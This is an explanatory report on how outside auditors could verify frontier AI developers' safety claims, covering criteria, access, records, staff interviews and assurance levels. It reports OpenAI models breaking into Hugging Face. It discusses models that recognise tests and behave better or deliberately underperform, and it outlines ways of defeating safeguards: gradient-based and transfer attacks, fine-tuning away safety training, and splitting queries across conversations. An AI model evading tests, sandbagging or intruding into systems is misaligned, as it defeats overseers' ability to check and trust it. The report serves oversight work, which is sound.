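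OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had no definitive way to measure such independence, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

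Even with every relevant document, an auditor might not have been able to reach a verdict. The two sides mostly agreed about what OpenAI had done, but the auditor would have had to choose between two readings of the framework. On OpenAI's reading, the auditor would also have had to judge an ability that nobody knew how to measure. A verdict against OpenAI could have been expensive, because California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means and also has to carry it out.

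Developers can avoid some of these arguments by assuming the worst. OpenAI did this when it said it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. An auditor has little reason to challenge a finding that leads to stricter safeguards, and can concentrate on claims that let the developer do less, like the one about M. For similar reasons, financial auditors tend to worry more about overstated profits than understated ones. But an auditor still has to check which safeguards a cautious assumption requires, since the Codex dispute arose after OpenAI had made one.

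M's developer could also define its terms, for example by calling help "significant" if novices with access to M complete 30% more steps of a harmless laboratory task than novices with only a search engine. Outsiders could check whether M meets that definition, but they might also find that performance on the harmless task poorly predicts performance on the dangerous one. The definition would then have made the developer's claim easier to verify but less relevant to safety.

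### Models used only inside the company

One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating would have required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports that several experts said the models seemed to meet the definition of Critical. The Midas Project's founder agreed on a plain reading, but noted that the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and that it was unclear whether the exploits in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer the question at the time.

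Outsiders cannot test an internal model because they cannot use it, and they may not know it exists. It also has no release date to prompt a review. Some of the questions change too, because M's filter is meant to stop the public from misusing M, whereas the main worries with an internal model are theft, misuse by staff and what the model might do by itself.

Anthropic decides whether an internal model is risky enough to include in a Risk Report, but it must always include models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Because the 30 days start with Anthropic's own determination, an auditor who checked only whether the company met the deadline could miss a determination that came months late. The auditor would need a list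 of every internal model, preferably compiled from computing records, and Anthropic's reasons for excluding any it left out.

### A proposal for compliance reviews

Compliance is still the easiest of the three questions for an outsider to assess. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes three versions of a compliance review, which a company can combine, and leaves adequacy to a separate kind of review.

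| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
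| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Controls turn broad promises into specific actions that a reviewer can check. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough, and a company might promise to keep it accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. A reviewer can test a random sample of these controls. Even if all of them are in place, the safety case could still be wrong, because people can attend a meeting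 and miss the problem.

The minimalist version would do little for the public. A company that failed its review could announce that one of the world's best-known accounting firms had reviewed it, without disclosing the result, and many people would assume it had passed. The more ambitious version is the first that would give outsiders something to rely on, and Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage it on their first attempt.

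Even the comprehensive version leaves the company with a lot of control. The company defines the key areas in advance and may choose to act only on the findings it accepts. This is understandable, because Homewood and colleagues were designing a voluntary scheme that companies might plausibly adopt. However, a financial auditor's adverse opinion stands whether or not the company agrees.

### What an auditor can use as a standard

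Auditors judge a claim against benchmarks called criteria. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the main international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, defines a misstatement as a difference between what a company reports and what it would have reported if it had applied the criteria properly. If the criteria are too vague to determine what the company should have reported, an auditor cannot show that what it did report is wrong.

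The accountancy body ICAEW sets out the profession's five tests for suitable criteria:

- **Relevance:** they help readers of the auditor's report make decisions.
- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that could affect the conclusion.
- **Reliability:** similarly qualified auditors would reach reasonably consistent results.
- **Neutrality:** they are free from bias.
- **Understandability:** readers would not interpret them in significantly different ways.

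A developer's framework may do quite well on relevance, since it covers dangers that the public cares about. Completeness is more doubtful. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies scores near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so an auditor could confirm every item in a framework and still miss a danger that nobody had listed. The Codex dispute suggests problems with reliability and understandability, because informed people read the same wording and reached opposite conclusions.

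Lack of neutrality may be the biggest problem, because developers write their own rules. The Midas Project makes the same complaint in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

Accountants can accept criteria that a company wrote itself, such as an internal code of conduct. But an auditor may not presume that criteria are suitable unless they are established or set by law, according to FRAS Canada's *Suitable criteria*. ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under a law or regulation. If so, the rule is probably too vague, and management should write a document explaining how it applied the rule. The auditor's opinion then refers to both the rule and the document.

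M's developer could do this by explaining what "significantly" means and why it chose 70%. That would make the framework clearer, but the developer would still be writing its own rules. Asking for a lighter review would not solve the problem either, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

The furniture maker, by contrast, cannot decide that a debt no longer counts after a bad year, because an outside board writes the accounting rules for it and its competitors. The rules leave room for judgement, so two honest companies can make different estimates of how many customers will fail to pay. But an auditor can say when an estimate falls outside what the rules allow, and an investor can compare the two companies. AI has no such rules yet. Illinois's AI law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but these cover how auditors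 should work, not how safe a model should be.

### Common standards now or later

The case for writing common standards soon is fairly strong. The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards makes the results of outside assessments hard to compare. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the improvement would therefore require no new science. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

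The main worry is that early standards would be bad. Anthropic's history is the best evidence for this. Its first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the danger threshold, but the company later conceded that its techniques could not estimate such margins with confidence. It also found that testing every three months led teams to favour frequent tests over better ones, and that fixed lists of future safeguards were "overly rigid". The person who led the 2026 rewrite felt that some old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts", according to the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a government had turned the 2023 policy into law, developers might still be producing margin estimates that nobody believed.

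Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since looser rules also make its work easier. But the problem is real. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes it as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that do not work by acting too early, or leave people exposed by waiting. In its analysis of the rewrite, GovAI judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

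This worry applies mostly to tests and thresholds, so it is a poor reason to delay rules about records. A standard could already require developers to log every run of a safety test, identify the exact model tested, list their internal models, and publish any framework change, with reasons, before relying on it. Under those rules, a verifier could have settled several of the assertions about M without anyone having to agree on the 70% cutoff.

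Who can change the cutoff may be the more important issue. Accounting boards amend their rules regularly, so common standards need not be permanent. A board might struggle to keep up with a company that revises its policy as often as Anthropic does, and slow updates could leave a new danger uncovered. But the board would have no model of its own to release, and so would not have that reason to loosen the cutoff.

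## Evidence: what the auditor must see and how far it can be trusted

Even if everyone accepted the 70% cutoff for model M, an auditor would still have to find out what M really scored, which versions the developer tested and whether the filter was on. Nearly all the evidence is on the developer's computers, so the auditor needs permission to see it and a way to check that it is genuine and complete.

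### Kinds of access

In early 2024, outsiders who tested the leading closed models could do little more than type something in and read the reply, as any paying customer can. This is called black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors also need white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the model's inner workings, and outside-the-box access to material such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Grey-box access is a partial view of the inner workings, for example the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

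Testers can show that a model has a fault by finding one bad answer, but no finite number of questions can show that it has none. Testers also cannot tell which part of the system produced an answer. If the public version of M refuses a question about a pathogen, M may not know the answer, M may know it but have learned in training to refuse, or the filter may have blocked the exchange. The difference matters a lot for a biological-weapons threshold, since anyone who stole M could run it without the filter. An auditor who gets a version of M without its safeguards can measure M's knowledge and the filter separately.

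White-box access also lets an auditor see a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, and its activations, the numbers it produces as it processes a question. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to a question would change the answer and use this to search for questions that defeat the safeguards, which is usually faster than trial and error. Testers without the weights sometimes develop an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one, which worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little more. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, so fine-tuning can expose abilities that the training had only hidden.

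Activations might even provide some evidence that a model lacks a fault. For example, an auditor may worry that a model panders to its users' politics. Reading sample chats can reveal pandering but never rule it out. If a classifier trained on the model's activations cannot predict whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. However, these methods are still imperfect, and the classifier may be too weak to find the information.

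*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, but not that it is sufficient. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works whatever the system's design, and carries less security risk than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since even an auditor with every document about M should also query it. But the case for black-box access also relies on the claim that its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, which is true only if the model responds to tests as it would to any other request.

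Since 2024, the list of what auditors should see has grown beyond the model. Brundage and colleagues add the company's allocation of computing power, its governance records and interviews with its staff. They note that a sound test of one component can mislead auditors about the whole company. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguish permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them. They also note that the EU's code of practice promises outside evaluators "sufficient access", but that nobody has settled how much access is sufficient.

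| Access | What it could show about M | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What users can get from M today | Whether M lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards hide it |
| M without safeguards | How much M can help when nothing restrains it | How well the safeguards work |
| Model internals | Stronger evidence about hidden abilities and possible attacks | What the company knew and decided |
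| Training and test records | Which versions the developer tested, and their scores | Whether the records are complete |
| Security systems | Who can copy the weights or turn off the filter | Whether an intruder got in without leaving a trace |
| Decision records | Who approved the release, when, and on what information | What people said but did not write down |
| Confidential interviews | Whether staff had doubts, and where to look for missing records | Whether the staff are right |

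A compliance review relies mainly on the last four rows. An auditor cannot learn from M's weights whether the chief executive saw the risk assessment before approving the release.

### Evidence from outside the company

Financial auditors have an advantage over auditors of AI developers because other parties keep their own records of a company's transactions. If a customer owes the furniture maker $50,000, the customer's accounts should show the same debt, and the bank has its own record of every payment. PCAOB standards treat evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

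How evidence reaches the auditor also matters. A company can edit a bank statement before forwarding it by email. Under a new rule explained in PCAOB (2025) guidance, the auditor must understand where such material came from and evaluate whether it is reliable.

Much of the modern practice goes back to a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, that came to light in 1938. According to the American Institute of Accountants (1939), then the profession's national body, the company's balance sheet for the end of 1937 listed about $70 million of inventory and money owed by customers, of which about $19 million did not exist. The president, the assistant treasurer and the head of the stock department were allegedly brothers living under false names, and a fourth brother helped from outside the company.

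They invented a trade in crude drugs. The company supposedly bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored them until an agent sold them abroad and a private finance house collected the money. All seven firms were dummies that produced paperwork. The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, including work at the branches. They compared invoices, shipping notices and stock records, which agreed because the same people had forged them.

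The auditors did not write to any customers to confirm their debts. They had raised the idea with the president, who asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary because the foreign accounts looked excellent, with large payments arriving soon after the year end. They did get confirmations of the stock, which came by post from the five suppliers directly to the auditors' offices, but those were forgeries too.

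The profession responded with *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1939), which made it normal for auditors to attend stock counts and to write to customers about what they owe. Today, the company's staff still count the stock, but a US auditor who gives an opinion without watching the count has to justify that opinion if the stock is material and watching was practical.

A visit to the supposed warehouses in Canada would probably have exposed the fraud. Sending more letters might have failed, since the dummy firms could have answered them. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after a similar failure. Its auditors had received fabricated bank confirmations for €1.9 billion in nonexistent cash through intermediaries that the company controlled. A confirmation is outside evidence only if the auditor contacts the outside party directly and has good reason to believe that the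 party is real and independent.

Confirmations still have some value despite these cases, because they make fraud harder. The McKesson fraud took four brothers, seven dummy firms and years of forged correspondence, which most dishonest managers would find much harder to arrange than altering an internal spreadsheet.

### What outsiders know about an AI developer

An auditor of M would have fewer outsiders to ask. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company knows how much computing power it used and when. This information could reveal a large training run that the developer had left off its list of models, but probably not a missing run of the 200 questions about laboratory methods, which takes very little computing power. Chip makers know how many chips they sold to the developer but not how the developer used them.

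These outsiders may not be very independent either. Google runs its own data centres, so its cloud records are internal. Amazon and Google both rent computers to Anthropic and have invested in it. A financial auditor would want to know about those investments, although they don't make the companies' bills unreliable.

Customers can confirm some things about the product, such as when a new version arrived. Other companies that sell access to M could confirm whether the filter was running on their services. Testing partners also have their own records. Irregular, for instance, should have some record of the tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet.

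The victims of an incident may have the best outside evidence. An auditor could compare Hugging Face's logs of the July intrusion with OpenAI's account of what its models did and when. But this evidence exists only once something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Hurel and colleagues point out that there is still no comprehensive system for publicly reporting incidents in which people misuse or exploit AI models.

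Some important facts have no outside record. A debt appears in two companies' accounts, but only the developer has a record of a bad test score, a warning from a worried employee, an abandoned test, or a decision to leave an internal model out of a Risk Report. To check completeness, the auditor would depend almost entirely on the developer's records.

An AI auditor can repeat last year's test if the developer has kept the model, whereas a financial auditor cannot recount last year's stock. The AI auditor first has to confirm that the model is the same one, for example by calculating a fingerprint, a short code derived from all the weights that would almost certainly change if someone altered even one of them. If the tested model and the model on the public servers have the same fingerprint, they have the same weights. The auditor would still need evidence that those servers use that copy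 to answer customers, and would have to check the filter and other settings separately.

### Records made at the time

Because so much depends on the developer's records, it matters when they were made. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events.

Suppose the auditor asks M's developer for its test results six months after the release. An employee puts together a folder and leaves out one run that crashed and another that seemed to have a faulty setup. The employee may be acting honestly, but the auditor can't judge whether the setup really was faulty. If the developer's software had numbered every run automatically, the auditor would see that runs 37 and 52 were missing and could ask for them.

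The developer also says that it chose the 70% cutoff before it knew M's score. A memo dated before the test would support this, but a memo with the same reasoning written six months after the test would not, because by then the developer knew that M had scored 61%.

Old records can also be false. At McKesson & Robbins, the ordinary accounting department entered fake sales alongside real ones, at the time they supposedly happened. AI developers could make later tampering harder by calculating a fingerprint of their logs each day and depositing it with an outside body. The fingerprint would not reveal the logs' contents, but it would no longer match if someone later changed or deleted an entry. It would not help if the developer had never logged a run, so the auditor would also need to test whether the logging software catches everything, perhaps by starting a few runs and looking for them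 in the log.

Letting an auditor look at records at any time, not just during the annual review, also gives the developer less opportunity to tidy them up. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would give verifiers this right, including access to unredacted material. Frequent access would help with another problem. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues, who describe this problem, want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they no longer hold.

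### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about giving auditors this access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it and without its filter. Training methods are valuable trade secrets. Records of biological tests may contain the information that the safeguards are meant to protect.

In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Black-box access also has risks. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used answers from OpenAI's models on a large scale to train a competing model, a technique known as distillation.

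Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. The table below gives some of their ratings.

| Access | Theft of the model | Rivals learning how to build it | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | Low | Not applicable | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | High |
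| Changing its internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, mostly from three online workshops, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the paper's real examples did not involve outside evaluators. Google funded the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops. Even so, the paper favours controls matched to each risk over blanket restrictions.

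If the ratings are roughly right, the fear of theft is a weak reason to turn away a compliance reviewer. The reviewer mostly needs test results, which do not enable theft by themselves, and records such as board minutes, which the ratings do not cover. Test results are still sensitive because they may describe known weaknesses in the safeguards, but companies already know how to protect confidential documents.

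Auditors who need the model itself could work through a remote interface. They would write a program, which they could first develop on a mock model, and the developer's servers would run it on the real model and return only the results. Results alone can reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

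The alternative is for auditors to work at the developer's offices, on machines from which they cannot remove data. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent. It employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors may be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. This is plausible, though competitors could try to hire the auditors too.

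Hurel and colleagues add security screening for evaluators, physical login keys, accounts that expire automatically, logs of every session and contracts that require evaluators to report breaches. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. But if the developer's own model wrote the summaries, the auditor would be relying on a system that the audit was meant to check.

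Some of these controls could get in the way of an audit. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to request only the access that their task requires. This is sensible for someone testing M's knowledge of biology, but an auditor looking for a test that the developer left out cannot know which folder it will be in. Session logs could also show the developer the auditor's test questions, and the developer could then train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. It would be better for a security team or an outside body to keep the logs away from the people who train the model.

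Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards, whereas auditors of listed US companies must keep their working papers for seven years, partly so that a regulator can inspect the work. A sealed copy on the developer's premises, which the developer could not open or delete alone, might reconcile the two requirements.

### Models that behave differently under test

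None of this ensures that a test gives an accurate picture, even if it was actually run on the model in question. Counting the chairs in a warehouse doesn't change how many there are, but a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an oddly tidy scenario or an invented company name, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

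Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them, as US regulators announced in 2015. An AI model, however, could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing about it.

This can make an auditor's sample far too small. Suppose M misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks. If M behaved the same way in tests, an auditor who ran 59 of them would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Now suppose M recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. It would misbehave in only 0.5% of tests, and the chance of 59 clean results would rise to about 74% (0.995 to the power of 59). The auditor would need almost 600 tests to bring the risk of missing the problem back to 5%, and no number would be enough if M recognised every test.

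The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

An auditor can respond by building tests from real tasks, so that M has fewer signs of a test to notice, and by comparing M's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use, if privacy rules allow it. With white-box access, the auditor can also search M's activations for signs that it has recognised a test, or fine-tune it to bring out abilities it may be concealing. Each method could fail with a capable enough model. At a minimum, an audit report should state how often the model seemed to notice that it was under test, so that readers can decide how far to discount its good behaviour.

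### Interviews with staff

A developer's employees know things that may not be in any record. An engineer may remember that a test was cut short to meet a release date, or that a colleague objected to the 70% cutoff. An auditor could not rely on this memory alone, since the engineer might be mistaken or have a grudge. But the auditor would learn where to look, which is particularly useful when the main worry is that something is missing. For this to work, employees have to believe they can speak to the auditor safely.

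In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

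The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can be monitored. According to the researchers' joint letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers also warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

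The public evidence does not show which account is right. The two may be partly compatible, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has a legitimate reason to protect. Either way, employees who have heard that a colleague lost his job over his contact with METR, and who don't know what he did wrong, may decide it is safest to tell OpenAI's next evaluator very little.

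A developer could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing with the auditor, before the interviews, on what staff may disclose, and by telling staff what was agreed. The auditor should choose whom to interview and meet them without a manager present. It should also be able to contact people who left recently, since their reasons for leaving may be relevant and they may have less to lose by talking. US law already forbids a listed company's directors and officers from coercing or misleading its financial auditors. A similar rule for AI audits could also protect employees who answer an auditor's questions in good faith, even if they disclose slightly more than they were allowed to.

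## How much assurance an audit of catastrophic risk can give

Even an auditor with access to complete records and candid staff would still have to decide how strong a conclusion the evidence supports. Financial auditors can choose between reasonable assurance and limited assurance, which is weaker. The most detailed equivalent for AI is the set of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in the January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*.

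They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Testing only the public version of a model may reveal something important, but it is not an audit in this sense.

The audits Brundage and colleagues propose would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. This scope is broader than that of most companies' safety frameworks, but it excludes slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

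### Why the audit covers the whole company

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still be wrong about the company that made it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The invented example of model M, with its biology test and filter, shows how this could happen.

The auditor might approve M while the developer's staff use an unfiltered version with wider permissions, or the developer might loosen the filter a week after the audit. M might refuse a dangerous question in one conversation but answer it when a program splits it across twenty conversations. The public service might be well protected while a copy of M's weights is on a poorly guarded research server.

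Judging a company by its models alone can also make it look worse than it is, since a model with alarming abilities may be fairly safe inside strong controls. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. If the computing records are inconsistent, the company may be hiding a model or may not know what its own staff are running.

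The events of 2026 support auditing whole companies. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it. But whole-company audits are slow and expensive, and Brundage and colleagues say that combining the findings into an overall assessment of a company's risk still needs research.

### The four levels

The table shows what each level would involve. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026 that depend on investment.

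| Level | Duration | Typical access | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Also a partial view of the model's internals, samples of test logs, computing and decision records, and interviews across the company | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
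| AAL-3 | Several years | Also all model weights and training data, any process or decision, and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They could discover that M gives dangerous help under standard tests, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policy. They could not detect an undisclosed model, an ability that only skilled testers can bring out, or deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among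 the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests, remove the safeguards to see what the model can do, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They might well find that M's developer had tested five versions and reported only the lowest score. But they still assume that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

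At AAL-3, auditors do without most of that trust. They can look at anything, and they follow major decisions as the company makes them. They should catch most concealment, including a large secret training run if the computing records are good enough. They still assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

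AAL-4 is for that sceptical party, and its auditors assume that a well-funded company may be trying hard to cheat. Several teams work independently, make unannounced visits, offer bounties to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The idea comes from arms control and could be used, for example, to check an agreement between the US and China. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

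Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those whose best system in the past year was within three months of the state of the art. They describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible.

AAL-2 probably did not arrive on schedule in mid-2026, because it depended partly on standard methods, and Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. Some of the necessary pieces are appearing, though. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began a pilot in November with four outside groups, including protocols for a secure on-site workplace and discussions with staff.

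The technology for the highest levels of assurance is less developed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Topics included mathematical proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and sensors that monitor hardware.

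The largest developers can probably afford audits, since several million dollars a year is tiny compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November. Finding auditors may be harder. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

### AVERI and its first pilot

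Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched alongside the paper and works on standards, tools and policy for AI audits. It runs pilots but does not plan to become an audit firm. Kahn reported that at launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of several of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also accepts donations from the companies' current and former employees who are not executives. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no single donor supplies most of its money.

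These rules are fairly strict, but they still allow some financial ties. Employees of AI companies may own shares in them. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and wants auditors to check compliance with the standards it writes, so it would benefit if audits became common.

In August 2026 AVERI took part in a pilot that addressed one of the problems with giving auditors access. Usually, either the testers have to reveal their questions or the developer has to hand over the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and its partners tried to avoid both with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

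The test ran inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The two sides approved the code that the enclave would run, and the hardware produced evidence that it was running that code before the encrypted model and questions went in. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that neither group saw the weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers.

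The code can contain trade secrets, which makes it hard for the other side to approve. To address this, each side could hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts could perform only approved operations and could not connect to the network. But some of Google's code could be neither inspected nor restricted in this way, and AVERI went ahead knowing this. Google's own services also signed and checked the evidence about what the enclave was running. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent.

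According to MINT Research, the encryption added less than 5% to the computing needed, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score. The public learned that the method can work on a small commercial model, but not how safe that model is. This was a trial of an auditing tool rather than an audit of Gemini, because an audit has to end in a report to others.

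### How the levels differ from financial assurance

Brundage and colleagues borrow some vocabulary from accountancy. They call AAL-1 "limited assurance", and its sample conclusion resembles an accountant's statement that nothing has come to their attention. In both fields, more work and better evidence justify a stronger conclusion.

An accountant who moves from limited to reasonable assurance normally examines the same accounts against the same rules, but an AI auditor who moves from AAL-1 to AAL-3 goes from examining one system to examining the whole company. The higher level therefore gives more confidence in a different and much larger claim. A customer who compares two developers by their levels could easily overlook this.

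Reasonable assurance falls somewhere between AAL-2 and AAL-3 in how it treats deception. A financial auditor giving reasonable assurance has to look for material fraud but may miss a good forgery. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that nobody is actively lying, while an AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

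Reasonable assurance also has a long record behind it. When companies correct old accounts or collapse, they provide some evidence of how often auditors miss errors. The AALs have no comparable record, and everyone hopes catastrophes will never provide one. The levels describe how thoroughly the auditors looked, but they don't measure how likely the auditors are to be right.

A high assurance level also does not mean that a company is safe, since an AAL-3 audit could in principle establish with great confidence that the company's safeguards are very poor.

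### Materiality when one miss is enough

A financial auditor can tolerate an error of a few per cent, and an overstatement in one place may partly cancel an understatement in another.

Dangers do not cancel out like this. Suppose there are 20 ways to get M's help with a weapon, and the safeguards block 19. Only 5% of the ways remain open, but somebody who wants the weapon will look for the one that works. An auditor's report that covers the other 19 accurately but misses that one leaves out what its readers most needed to know.

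Percentage errors are also a poor guide to mistakes about probability. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 10 million and the true chance is one in 5 million, the risk is double the estimate, but few readers would act differently. If the developer says one in 10,000, the true chance is one in 1,000, and the disaster would kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year rather than 100, a difference most people would want to know about.

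Financial auditors can treat a small illegal payment as material because of its consequences. An AI auditor could apply the same principle and treat a fact as material if it could change the conclusion about whether a route to mass harm is open. An auditor who judged materiality by share of total traffic might have dismissed Anthropic's unfiltered contractor exchanges as too few to matter. Under a test based on consequences, the auditor would have to ask what the contractors could have obtained from the models and whether any of them had tried.

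Taken literally, though, this rule would make almost everything material, because someone can construct a path from nearly any flaw to disaster. The auditor needs limits, such as considering only harms above a certain number of deaths, or only attackers with a certain level of skill and money. A developer that set those limits itself could exclude the dangers it found most awkward, so someone else should set them. The audit report should also disclose them, even though US financial auditors do not disclose their materiality figures.

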